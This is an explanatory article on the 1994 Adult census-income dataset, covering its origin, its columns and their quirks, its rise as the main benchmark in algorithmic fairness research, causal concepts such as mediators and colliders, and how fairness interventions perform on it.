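# The Adult income dataset in algorithmic fairness research and its limits for causal analysis

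## What the Adult dataset records

Adult, also called Census Income, is a table of 48,842 people from a March 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Each row lists one person's age, education, occupation, sex, race and nine other attributes, along with a label for whether their income exceeded $50,000 a year. Although it was built for another purpose, the table became a standard test case in algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies whether automated predictions treat groups of people differently and how to reduce the difference. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a catalogue of more than two hundred datasets, ranks Adult as the most used in that literature.

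### Origin and first use

Barry Becker extracted the records from Census Bureau files. In spring 1996, he and Ronny Kohavi, who both worked on data mining at the computer manufacturer Silicon Graphics, donated them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. The repository's description identifies the source only as a "1994 Census database", but in *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the annual March supplement of the Current Population Survey (CPS). The CPS is the monthly household survey used to produce the official US unemployment figures, and the supplement collects additional information. Trained interviewers asked the questions in person or by phone. Respondents reported their own sex and race, choosing from two categories for sex and five for race. The Census Bureau openly expressed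 concern that people under-report their income in such surveys.

The first published study to use Adult, Kohavi's *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (1996), compares classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. Adult is one of its 29 datasets, along with others on mushrooms, chess positions and satellite images. The paper compares two established methods, naive Bayes and a decision tree program called C4.5. Naive Bayes estimates how common each column value is within each class (for example, what share of high earners have a bachelor's degree) and multiplies these frequencies, assuming that the columns are independent once the class is known. C4.5 repeatedly splits the data on whichever column best separates the classes. Naive Bayes learns quickly from few rows, but C4.5 was more accurate on some larger datasets, including Adult.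 Kohavi proposed a hybrid, NBTree, which splits the data like a tree and then fits a naive Bayes model inside each branch.

Adult suited this purpose because it was large. The paper describes it in a footnote, which mentions education and hours of work as predictors but not sex or race. The notes in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a copy of the early documentation, call Adult a "hard domain with a nice number of records" and list error rates of 16.1% for naive Bayes, 15.5% for C4.5 and 14.1% for NBTree. Predicting "$50,000 or less" for everybody gives an error rate of about 25%, which the best of these methods reduced by a little under half.

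### The columns and the label

The table below lists the 14 features and the label, with their values in the first record of *uci adult income*, a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models.

| Column | Content | First record |
|---|---|---|
| age | Age in years, 17 to 90 | 39 |
| workclass | Type of employer, or self-employment | State-gov |
| fnlwgt | Survey weight | 77,516 |
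| education | Highest level of schooling, 16 levels | Bachelors |
| education-num | The same level as a number, 1 to 16 | 13 |
| marital-status | Marital status, 7 values | Never-married |
| occupation | Broad occupational group, 14 values | Adm-clerical |
| relationship | Role in the household, 6 values | Not-in-family |
| race | 5 categories | White |
| sex | Female or Male | Male |
| capital-gain | Profit from selling assets, in dollars | 2,174 |
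| capital-loss | Loss from selling assets, in dollars | 0 |
| hours-per-week | Hours of work per week, 1 to 99 | 40 |
| native-country | Country of origin, 41 values | United-States |
| income (the label) | Above $50,000, or not | <=50K |

The first person in the dataset is a white American man of 39 who has never married and does not live with family. He holds a bachelor's degree, works 40 hours a week in an administrative or clerical job for a state government, and had $2,174 in capital gains. His income was $50,000 or less, but the dataset does not give the exact amount because Becker and Kohavi replaced it with a two-valued label.

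The fnlwgt column (short for "final weight") holds a survey weight, not a trait of the respondent. Surveys reach some kinds of people more often than others, so the Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight and adjusts it until the weighted totals match independent population estimates by state, by Hispanic origin, and by race, age and sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that nobody has a precise definition of the column as it appears in Adult. The mean weight is 189,664, which over 48,842 rows adds up to 9.3 billion, far more than the population of the United States. Dividing by 100 gives about 93 million, a believable number of American workers, so the column probably holds weights whose decimal point was dropped. Most researchers leave the column out, so the percentages they report describe the people in the file and only approximate the figures for the country.

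The two education columns record the same information, one as a label and the other as a number. "HS-grad" is always 9, "Bachelors" 13 and "Doctorate" 16. The numbers are ranks, not years of schooling. A high-school graduate has had about twelve years of schooling but is coded as 9, and the step from a vocational to an academic associate degree (11 to 12) is the same size as the step from a bachelor's to a master's (13 to 14). Removing education from an analysis requires deleting both columns.

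Marital-status records whether a person is married, divorced, separated, widowed or never married, with separate values for an absent spouse and for a spouse in the armed forces. Relationship records the person's place in a household as Husband, Wife, Own-child, Other-relative, Not-in-family or Unmarried. A married person is not always listed as Husband or Wife. The first hundred rows include a married federal clerk of 30 listed as Own-child, presumably because he lives in a parent's home, and a married man of 79 listed as Other-relative. "Unmarried" is confusing because it applies to some divorced and separated people as well as people who never married, while other divorced people are Not-in-family. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page (1996) lists these values without defining them.

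Capital-gain is zero for 92% of people, and capital-loss is zero for 95%. The highest gain, $99,999, is a cap that the Census Bureau applies to protect the identities of very rich respondents. Only three columns (workclass, occupation and native-country) have missing values, which affect 3,620 people, or 7.4%. Many researchers delete those rows and work with the remaining 45,222.

Becker kept only people who met four conditions:

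- age over 16;
- adjusted gross income, a tax figure equal to total income less certain deductions, over $100;
- a survey weight over 1;
- more than zero hours of work per week.

The conditions for including a record were meant to produce "reasonably clean records", but they also determine who can appear in the dataset, which matters for causal claims. Adult leaves out people without paid work or income of their own. It also includes some members of the same household but does not link them, so a user cannot match a husband with his wife.

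The label is also based on adjusted gross income. The KDD Census-Income dataset, a larger dataset from the same survey, uses total personal income instead, and according to its documentation the two labels may behave differently. In the full Adult dataset, 23.9% of people are above $50,000. That threshold was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000 according to Ding and colleagues.

Kohavi and Becker randomly split Adult into a training set of 32,561 people, from which a program learns, and a test set of 16,281, on which researchers measure its errors. Some papers give the size of Adult as 32,561 because they use only the training set.

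### The income gap between men and women

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) counts 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the file, a ratio of about two to one. Ding and colleagues place $50,000 at the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so about 11% of the women, or some 1,780, earn more than that. Among men and women together, 23.9% earn more than $50,000, or about 11,690 people. About 9,900 of them must therefore be men, which is about 30% of the men in the file.

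The shares earning more than $50,000 vary slightly with how the data are prepared. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports 32% of men and 12% of women in its version. Deleting incomplete rows alone raises the overall share from 23.9% to 24.8%.

There are two common ways to express the gap. The difference is 30 − 11 = 19 percentage points. The odds ratio compares the odds of a high income, meaning the share above the line divided by the share below it:

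(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.11 / 0.89) = 0.429 / 0.124 ≈ 3.5

A man's odds of having an income above $50,000 are about three and a half times a woman's, but he is only about 2.7 times as likely to have one, which is the ratio of the two shares (30 / 11). Statisticians like the odds ratio because comparing low incomes instead of high ones simply inverts it, which is not true of a ratio of shares.

### Terms for fairness

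A *protected attribute* is a characteristic by which researchers group people to check predictions for unfairness. In Adult this is usually sex or race, and sometimes age. Le Quy and colleagues note that most studies reduce the five race categories to white and non-white, and they themselves split age into two groups, 25 to 60 and all other ages.

A *proxy* is another column that carries information about a protected attribute. The clearest example in Adult is the relationship column, where the values "Wife" and "Husband" indicate a person's sex even when a program isn't given the sex column.

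*Demographic parity*, which some authors call statistical parity, demands that favourable predictions be equally frequent in each group. Write Ŷ = 1 for a prediction of "above $50,000" and S for sex. The requirement is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = male) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = female)

where the vertical bar means "among people with". If a program predicts a high income for 250 of 1,000 men and 80 of 1,000 women, it misses demographic parity by 17 points. Some researchers take the ratio of the two rates in place of the difference and call it disparate impact; Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, apply this index to Adult. For the true labels the ratio is 11 / 30, or about 0.37, where 1 would be equality.

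*Equal opportunity* looks only at people whose true label is favourable. With Y for the true label, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = male) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = female)

Suppose the test data contain 100 men and 100 women who earn more than $50,000, and the program correctly classifies 60 of the men and 45 of the women. It then misses equal opportunity by 15 percentage points, regardless of how it classifies everyone else. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires the program to classify men and women who earn $50,000 or less correctly at equal rates.

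On Adult, a program that made no mistakes would satisfy equal opportunity, because it would find every high earner of either sex, but it would miss demographic parity by the full 19 points. Le Quy and colleagues consider it a weakness of demographic parity that it ignores the true labels. But the labels may themselves result from unfair pay or hiring, in which case a program that reproduces them faithfully also reproduces the unfairness. Which criterion is right depends partly on what causes the income gap.

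### Terms for causes

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A small graph for Adult might be sex → education → income, with another arrow directly from sex to income. Each arrow is a claim about the world that researchers have to defend. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to Adult that looks like a causal graph, but its arrows encode only statistical dependence between columns. It contains an arrow from sex to race because the proportions of men and women in the dataset differ between racial groups, not because sex affects race.

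A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. *Causal Domain Adaptation with Copula Entropy based Conditional Independence Test* (2022) adopts the hypothesis that sex changes the distribution of education in Adult, which in turn leads to unequal incomes. Under this hypothesis, education is a mediator. It is almost certainly not the only one, because *PLUTO* (2014), which presents a statistical method and tries it on this data, finds that at every level of education a smaller share of women than of men has a high income.

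A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Age is a confounder of marriage and income. A 19-year-old is less likely than a 45-year-old to be married and less likely to earn $50,000, so married people would have higher incomes in Adult even if marriage had no effect on pay. Comparing people of the same age removes this part of the association.

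A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and comparing people within groups defined by a collider can mislead. Suppose that half of all men and half of all women hold a degree, and that employers hire men as managers with or without a degree but hire women as managers only if they have one. Sex and education are unrelated in the population, but among managers every woman has a degree and only half the men do. An analyst who looks only at people with the value "Exec-managerial" in the occupation column therefore finds an association between sex and education that was produced by selection into management.

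One column can have more than one of these roles. In the graph sex → occupation → income, occupation is a mediator, and comparing men and women within the same occupation removes the part of the income gap that arises because the sexes do different jobs. If education also affects occupation, the same comparison conditions on a collider. Whether to adjust for occupation therefore depends on the research question and the causal graph, and the dataset contains neither.

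### Association and cause

The 19-point gap is an association, a comparison between the men and the women in the file. A causal claim compares the incomes that the same people would have under two different conditions, but the survey records each person under only one. Inferring a causal effect from the gap requires assumptions about everything else that differs between the groups.

Confounding is less of a worry for sex than for marriage, because no column in Adult is a plausible cause of a person's sex. Mediators and selection are still concerns, and marriage illustrates both. According to *PLUTO*, about 62% of the men and 15% of the women are married. Among people with a civilian spouse, 47% of the women and 45% of the men have incomes above $50,000, so the gap is slightly reversed in this group. The overall rate for women is about 11%. Married women account for about 7 of those 11 percentage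 points (15% of 47%), which leaves a rate of about 4.5% among the other women. If 62% of the women had been married and the rates within each group had stayed the same, about 31% of all women would have had incomes above $50,000, enough to close the gap with men.

These percentages do not establish that marriage explains the gap. They also imply that the file contains some 20,000 married men and about 2,400 married women. Marriage in the United States in 1994 joined one man and one woman, so most of the wives must be missing, probably because of the filters on income and hours. The wives who remain may be unusually high earners, in which case the reversal among married people is a product of selection. Alternatively, marriage may be associated with different working lives for men and women, through hours, occupation or the care of children, in which case marital status belongs somewhere on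 the path from sex to income. Under either account, employers could also be refusing to pay women equally. The dataset's 48,842 rows are compatible with all of these explanations.

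## How the records were traced and how the dataset spread

### Matching the columns to the survey

Until 2021, no published document identified the exact source of Adult's records. The phrase "1994 Census database" could have meant any of several Census Bureau data products. The dataset's notes, which Grinnell College hosts as *uci census codebook*, contain a hint in their explanation of fnlwgt, which mentions weights "on the CPS files". But this hint did not show which survey variable each column came from.

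Ding and colleagues started from the KDD Census-Income dataset, which Kohavi had also helped to create. Its documentation, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), names the Current Population Surveys of 1994 and 1995 as the source and lists the Census Bureau's internal names for its columns. Two of those names, AAGE for age and AGI for adjusted gross income, also appear in the conditions that Becker used to select Adult's records. Ding's group put questions to Becker and Kohavi as well. They then searched the March 1994 supplement in IPUMS, a collection at the University of Minnesota that republishes census and survey records for researchers. The supplement has more than 400 variables there, and Adult has 15 columns, counting the label. For each column, the group did the following:

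1. They searched IPUMS by keyword for variables that might correspond to the column.
2. For each candidate, they used the CPS documentation to write a translation from the survey's codes to Adult's values.
3. For each row of Adult, they looked for the most similar CPS record, comparing the candidate and all the columns they had already matched.
4. They accepted the candidate only if every row of Adult had a CPS record that agreed with it on all of these columns.

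The fourth step makes the test stricter as more columns are added. Almost any age variable would pass at the start, because a large survey includes people of every age. By the tenth column, each row needs a CPS record with the same age, sex, education, occupation and so on, and a wrong variable is likely to leave some rows without a match. Suppose one survey variable gives the hours a person worked last week and another gives their usual hours. The two agree for most people, but somebody who was ill last week might have a 10 in one and a 40 in the other. If no other survey record matches that person's row, that row alone is enough to reject the wrong variable.

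Ding and colleagues found exact matches for 13 of the 15 columns. For native-country, they found a variable that agreed for the vast majority of rows, but the rest matched only after they recoded people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown". Adult's documentation lists neither country among the possible values, and they do not know why. They also compared fnlwgt with every weight variable in the IPUMS version of the survey and found one with a similar distribution, but none that matched exactly.

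The group then applied Adult's inclusion conditions to the CPS records and obtained IPUMS Adult, a reconstruction with 49,531 people, 689 more than the original. They attribute the surplus to fnlwgt, because Becker had required a weight over 1 and they had no matching variable with which to apply this condition. If they are right, the additional people probably have a weight of zero. The smallest weight in Adult is 12,285, so the cutoff at 1 does not seem to have split a continuous range of weights.

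There is a second discrepancy in the experiments. Ding and colleagues report randomly splitting the 49,531 people into 32,094 for training and 13,755 for testing, but these add up to only 45,849. The other 3,682 people are 7.4% of the file, the same share as incomplete rows in Adult, so the group probably deleted incomplete rows before splitting the data.

A row of Adult and its matching CPS record may describe different people, since two respondents can agree on all 13 columns. But the survey and its variables have almost certainly been identified correctly, because a wrong variable would have had to match 48,842 rows by chance. The main benefit of IPUMS Adult is that it gives incomes in dollars, so researchers can change the $50,000 threshold and repeat their experiments. It is harder to share than the original, because IPUMS restricts redistribution and permits use of the reconstruction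 only for replication, whereas the UCI repository distributes Adult under an open licence.

### Missing values, caps and categories

A datasheet is a standard set of more than fifty questions about how a dataset was created, what it contains and how people may use it. Creators normally complete one when they release their data. Twenty-six years after Adult's release, Alessandro Fabris and three colleagues at the University of Padua completed one for it, largely from Census Bureau documents, as an appendix to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*.

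They attribute the missing values to problems in recording or coding the data, or to respondents who could not remember. The counts suggest a more systematic cause. Workclass is missing for 2,799 people, occupation for 2,809 and native-country for 857. Only 3,620 rows are incomplete, so at least 1,988 people must lack both workclass and occupation, and the near-equal totals for those two fields suggest that almost everyone missing one is missing the other. So many people are unlikely to have forgotten both. They may have had no job when interviewed but have worked during the previous year, the period the March supplement covers.

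Many researchers delete the 3,620 incomplete rows. The shares of high earners with and without those rows, given in *uci census codebook*, imply that only about 480 of the people in them, or 13%, have incomes above $50,000. High incomes are about half as common in this group as among the people who remain.

Workclass also has a value, "Never-worked", that contradicts Becker's rule of including only people who worked at least one hour a week. The ten people who have a workclass but no occupation probably have this value. That would explain why Le Quy and colleagues, who deleted the incomplete rows, list seven workclass values while the datasheet lists eight.

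Other faults come from the format of the file. Becker and Kohavi replaced the word "Unknown" with a question mark. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), which uses Adult as a worked example, warns that common data-analysis software treats the question mark as a category and reports no missing values unless the user specifies otherwise. Each comma in the file is also followed by a space, and unless the user changes another setting, the software reads " Private" and "Private" as different values. In the native-country column, the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists "Columbia", "Holand-Netherlands" and "Trinadad&Tobago". It also lists "Hong" and "South", presumably Hong Kong and South Korea cut off at the space. The misspellings don't harm a classifier, which needs only consistent labels, but they can mislead people who interpret its results.

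Some numbers in the file are not the respondents' real values. Capital gains are capped at $99,999, a practice called top-coding. Only 4,035 people have any capital gain, and their average is about $13,000, so a few capped values can noticeably affect results that depend on this column. Age also appears to be capped, with 90 probably meaning "90 or over". The datasheet's percentages imply that about 54 people are listed as 90 and none as older, compared with only about 130 people aged 80 to 89. The bureau also filled in some missing answers with estimates, and no column in Adult distinguishes these from answers that people gave.

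Respondents took part voluntarily and gave their consent at the start of the interview. They knew that the Census Bureau had selected them for statistical research, but nobody told them that their answers would become part of Adult. It is unknown whether they could later withdraw. Adult contains no birth dates or postal codes, which most easily identify a person. However, Fabris and colleagues point out that the work of Ding's group lets people link Adult's rows to the fuller CPS records, and that the bureau's studies have found combinations of columns in its files that could identify respondents. The bureau removed or altered those combinations.

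The two columns that matter most for fairness research, sex and race, have no missing values. Le Quy and colleagues list 9 missing values for sex, but this is probably an error, since the datasheet and the University of Toronto notes both list missing values only in the three columns above. The five categories for race differ greatly in size: White (85.5% of the file), Black (9.6%), Asian or Pacific Islander (3.1%), American Indian or Eskimo (1.0%) and Other (0.8%). When researchers merge the last four into "non-white", two thirds of that group are Black, and the smaller categories have little influence on any measured disparity. Fabris and colleagues consider the Asian or Pacific Islander category outdated.

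In March 1994 the Census Bureau added 2,500 housing units to its sample to get more reliable figures for Hispanic people. Adult has no column for Hispanic origin, though the KDD dataset does. With Adult, a researcher can check how a program treats Hispanic people only through country of origin, which misses those born in the United States.

### From general benchmark to fairness benchmark

For Adult's first 13 years, researchers used it mainly to test accuracy. The earliest fairness paper using Adult that Ding and colleagues know of is *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints* (2009) by Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy. Calders and his colleagues wanted to make a classifier's predictions statistically independent of a protected attribute, which amounts to demographic parity. They chose Adult partly because it records such attributes. A year earlier, Dino Pedreschi,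 Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini had used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers at a German bank, for related work on discrimination. German Credit was in the same archive, but it is much smaller than Adult and never became as popular.

Ding and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and others, *Learning Fair Representations*, with making Adult popular. Zemel's method replaces each person's original columns with new numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the original information as possible while achieving demographic parity. Other researchers adopted it as a standard baseline for comparing new methods, and those who wanted to beat it had good reason to use the same data.

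Two free software toolkits, AI Fairness 360 from researchers at IBM and Fairlearn from researchers at Microsoft, made Adult easier to use. Both contain fairness interventions and ways of measuring their effects, and both include Adult as one of a few standard examples. The toolkits also spread particular ways of preparing the data. In their experiments, Ding and colleagues grouped ages and education levels as AI Fairness 360 does, and they took the code for all three interventions they tested from the two toolkits.

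Researchers also adopt conventions from earlier papers. Le Quy and colleagues justify leaving out fnlwgt by citing four earlier fairness papers, three of them by Calders, Kamiran or both. They divide ages at 25 and 60, following a 2017 paper by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and others. Neither choice is unreasonable, but the age groups are based more on precedent than on any theory of age discrimination in pay.

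Adult has remained in use since Ding's group proposed newer census data as a replacement. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a study of reliability in machine learning, includes experiments on Adult and on three tasks from the proposed replacement. *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, a 2026 textbook, still uses the 1994 records to teach readers how to handle a dataset, although this is evidence that the dataset is widely known, not that fairness researchers use it. The *Adult Census Dataset* page in Fairlearn's user guide calls Adult a popular benchmark for comparing interventions but now directs readers to the datasets that Ding's group intended to replace it.

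### How many papers use it

Ding and colleagues estimated in 2021 that more than 300 papers related to algorithmic fairness had used Adult. They based the estimate on bibliographic information from Google Scholar, which covers journals, conferences and unpublished manuscripts. This coverage is broad, but without a total count of fairness papers, the estimate cannot show what share of them used Adult.

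Fabris and colleagues used a narrower and more systematic method. They searched the proceedings of seven conferences on machine learning, computer vision, data mining and the ethics of AI, along with a series of specialist workshops, from 2014 to June 2021. They selected articles whose titles contained word fragments such as "fair", "bias", "discriminat" and "parit". Two of the researchers then read through the results and discarded articles that used the words in another sense, for example to discuss biased samples without reference to protected attributes, which left 558 articles. They counted a dataset as used if an article trained or tested an algorithm on it, or examined the data in depth.

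The table gives the six most used datasets by this method, with the number of rows in each from Le Quy and colleagues.

| Dataset | Content | Rows | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Americans and their incomes, 1994 | 48,842 | 118 |
| COMPAS | Defendants in a Florida county, with scores for their risk of reoffending, 2013–2014 | 7,214 | 81 |
| German Credit | Borrowers at a German bank, 1973–1975 | 1,000 | 35 |
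| Communities and Crime | US communities and their crime rates, 1995 | 1,994 | 26 |
| Bank Marketing | Clients of a Portuguese bank, 2008–2013 | 45,211 | 19 |
| Law School | US law students who entered in 1991 | 20,798 | 17 |

Adult appears in 21% of the 558 articles, COMPAS in 15% and German Credit in 6%. The same article can count towards several datasets. Many of the articles concern images, text or rankings, for which Adult would be no use, so its share among articles on tabular data must be higher than 21%. Of the 226 datasets that Fabris and colleagues documented, more than a hundred appear in only one article.

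The number of papers found depends heavily on the counting method. A third count, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, lists 257 papers on any subject that cite Adult, fewer than the number of fairness papers alone on Google Scholar. The most recent papers at the top of the UCI list date from 2019, so the list is clearly incomplete.

### Why researchers chose it

The usual explanations for Adult's popularity are that it is free, large and easy to obtain, records sex and race, and shows a wide income gap. Other datasets share some of these advantages, so comparing the datasets gives a rough idea of which advantages matter.

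Bank Marketing is free and almost as large as Adult, but its protected attributes are age and marital status. It appears in 19 articles, compared with 118 for Adult, which suggests that researchers use a dataset considerably more when it records sex and race. Law School records both for more than 20,000 people, yet it appears in only 17 articles. Programs use it to predict whether students pass the bar examination, and about 89% do, so the outcome varies less.

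The KDD dataset is the most informative comparison with Adult. It comes from the same survey and archive, records sex and race, uses the same $50,000 threshold and has six times as many rows. Yet it is not among the nine datasets that Fabris and colleagues found in ten or more articles, so public access, size and protected attributes cannot explain Adult's lead on their own.

Part of the remaining difference is practical. More than half of the rows in the KDD dataset have missing values, and only about 6% of its people are above the threshold, so predicting a low income for everybody is about 94% accurate. Le Quy and colleagues report that 10.0% of the men and 2.5% of the women in it have high incomes, a gap of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 19 in Adult. A wider gap is convenient for anyone presenting a fairness intervention because it leaves more disparity to reduce.

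Precedent probably explains the rest of Adult's spread. Fabris and colleagues believe that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit became standard because early and influential work used them, and that researchers then had a clear incentive to test new ideas on the same data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* supports this view, describing Adult, COMPAS and a corrected version of German Credit as a de facto benchmark that "we felt the need to include", while acknowledging that all three have problems.

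Comparing a new method with older ones is a legitimate reason to reuse a dataset, but results on Adult are often less comparable than they appear. Researchers differ in how they group race and age and in whether they delete incomplete rows, and according to Le Quy and colleagues, some do not specify what they did with those rows. Two papers can therefore both report a disparity on Adult but have measured it on different people divided into different groups.

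A dataset's popularity is also not evidence of its quality. German Credit ranks third in the count, and many articles use it to study discrimination by sex. But the data don't reliably show the borrowers' sex, because one code in the relevant column covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found articles still treating the column as a record of sex years later. COMPAS, in second place, measures reoffending by whether the police arrested someone again, which depends on where the police patrol and whom they watch.

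Adult has no error as serious as the one in German Credit, and its records come from trained interviewers and a carefully designed sample. Fabris and colleagues object chiefly to the task. They regard predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 in the 1990s as contrived and of little practical use, and they warn that measured accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to that threshold. Their count of 118 articles does not distinguish those that rest their whole argument on Adult from those that include it as a routine check among several datasets. They suggest interpreting the choice modestly, as a sign that researchers who use Adult know the customs of their field and did not invent data to suit their algorithm.

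## What experiments on Adult show about fairness methods

### The standard experiment

Most fairness experiments on Adult follow the same plan. A researcher trains a classifier on one part of the data, then uses the rest to measure its accuracy and how far it departs from demographic parity and equal opportunity between men and women. The researcher then applies a fairness intervention and repeats the measurements to see how much it reduced disparity and accuracy.

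The table below shows a worked example with invented counts. The test set has 2,000 men, of whom 600 earn more than $50,000, and 1,000 women, of whom 110 do. The shares of men and women above $50,000 (30% and 11%) match those in Adult.

| Invented example | No intervention | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men predicted above $50,000 | 500 | 360 | 440 |
| Correct predictions among them | 390 | 312 | 360 |
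| Women predicted above $50,000 | 80 | 180 | 110 |
| Correct predictions among them | 55 | 88 | 66 |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Demographic parity gap (men minus women) | 17 points | 0 | 11 points |
| Equal opportunity gap (men minus women) | 15 points | −28 points | 0 |

Without an intervention, the classifier predicts a high income for 25% of the men and 8% of the women. It correctly identifies 65% of the high-earning men (390 of 600) and 50% of the high-earning women (55 of 110). Enforcing demographic parity brings both prediction rates to 18% and lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. It also reverses the equal opportunity gap. The classifier now identifies 80% of the high-earning women and only 52% of the high-earning men, because it predicts a high income for the same share of each group, although a far smaller share of women are high earners. Many papers report only the absolute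 size of a gap, which hides such a reversal.

These measurements use only the prediction, the true label and the person's sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such measures "oblivious" because they ignore what the other columns mean. They prove that two situations can produce identical results on every oblivious test even when the variables depend on each other in different ways and people might judge the two situations differently. The standard experiment therefore cannot show why a gap exists.

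### How three interventions work

A fairness method can change the data before training, the training itself or the predictions afterwards. Ding and colleagues compared one well-known method of each kind.

The method that Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed changes the data. It creates a set of prototypes, which are in effect imaginary people with values in the same columns as the real ones. It then replaces each real person's record with a list of probabilities, one for each prototype, which are higher the more closely the person resembles that prototype. The program chooses the prototypes by minimising a weighted sum of three quantities:

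L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

L_z sums, over all prototypes, the difference between women's and men's average probabilities. L_x measures the error in reconstructing the original columns from the probabilities, and L_y measures the error in predicting income. The researcher sets the three weights A. Each prototype also has an income score between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted score is the average of these scores, weighted by the person's probabilities. If L_z is zero, men and women therefore have the same average score. This is slightly weaker than demographic parity, since two groups with equal averages can still have different shares above a cutoff.

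*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) changes how the classifier is trained. Ordinary training gives every error the same penalty, say 1. This method also adds or subtracts an amount for each high-income prediction, depending on the person's group. For demographic parity, these adjustments must average to zero over the training set. With two men for every woman, adding 0.1 for men means subtracting 0.2 for women. The penalty for wrongly predicting a high income is then 1.1 for a man and 0.8 for a woman, so the retrained classifier predicts high incomes for more women and fewer men.

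*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes the method as a repeated game between a learner and an auditor. The learner trains the best classifier under the current penalties, the auditor increases the penalty on whichever fairness constraint that classifier violates most, and the learner trains again. The result is a collection of classifiers, and the method picks one at random for each prediction, so the same person could receive different predictions on two occasions. Agarwal's group also describe a simpler search that yields a single classifier, possibly with some loss of accuracy or fairness.

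Hardt and his co-authors change how a trained classifier's scores become predictions, without retraining the classifier. Most classifiers first give each person a score, such as an estimated probability of a high income, and predict "above $50,000" if the score passes a cutoff. The researcher can set separate cutoffs for men and women. If the women's cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, every woman with a score between those values becomes a predicted high earner. For equal opportunity, the researcher adjusts the cutoffs until the classifier correctly identifies the same share of high earners in each group. Equalized odds can also require randomising some predictions, because one cutoff per group may not equalise both the false positive and false negative rates.

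Using separate cutoffs doesn't require retraining the model, but it does require knowing each person's sex when making a prediction. The reductions method needs that information only during training. Hardt and colleagues designed their method for equal opportunity and equalized odds. They criticise demographic parity because it allows a decision-maker to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the decision-maker selects the same share of each. Later researchers still use separate cutoffs to enforce demographic parity.

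### Results at the $50,000 threshold

All three methods can reduce disparities, but Hardt's paper demonstrates its method on credit scores, so the early results on Adult come from the other two. Zemel and colleagues used 45,222 rows to compare their method with ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness interventions. Their method reached very low disparity with fairly high accuracy. The average probability of belonging to a prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. They also removed age from the original data and tested how well the new representation predicted it. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the original columns, while the disparity between the sexes was more than 97% lower.

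Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on Adult and three other datasets, training on 75% of the rows. On Adult, they used sex as the protected attribute, and then four groups that combined sex with a white/non-white split. Almost every method they tried removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Their own method matched or beat the others, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Using a separate cutoff for each group removed the disparity almost completely but sometimes produced more errors.

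Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested eight interventions with four types of classifier, using three random splits of the data. The table shows their averages for Adult with sex as the protected attribute. Both gaps are absolute values.

| Intervention | What it changes | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
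| CoT | Data | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| LTDD | Data | 84.4% | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| FairMask | Data | 84.9% | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| ADV | Training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| EOP | Predictions | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| ROC | Predictions | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| MAAT | Several models combined | 84.4% | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| MirrorFair | Several models combined | 84.7% | 13.0 | 4.3 |

ADV trains the classifier against a second model that predicts each person's sex from the classifier's output. It reduces the demographic parity gap by almost three quarters and lowers accuracy by less than one point, but it more than doubles the equal opportunity gap. ROC, which changes predictions for people close to the cutoff, has a similar effect on the gaps but lowers accuracy much more, to 77.6%. That is only slightly better than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 75% of the time once incomplete rows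 are removed. The two methods with the smallest demographic parity gaps have the largest equal opportunity gaps, as in the invented example.

### Why accuracy is highest for women and Black people

Ding and colleagues trained a standard logistic regression on Adult that was 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% accurate on women and 91.4% on Black people. This differs from the common pattern, in which classifiers make more errors about historically disadvantaged groups.

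The income threshold explains this. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for every woman would be 89% accurate on women without using any other information about them. The same prediction would be 88% accurate for Black people but only about 70% accurate for men.

The logistic regression improves on this rule about equally for both sexes. If it is 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women, who make up a third of the file, it must be about 81% accurate on men. It reduces the error rate from 11% to 7.3% for women and from 30% to about 19% for men, slightly more than a third in each case. Its accuracy is higher on women mostly because so few of them are above the threshold.

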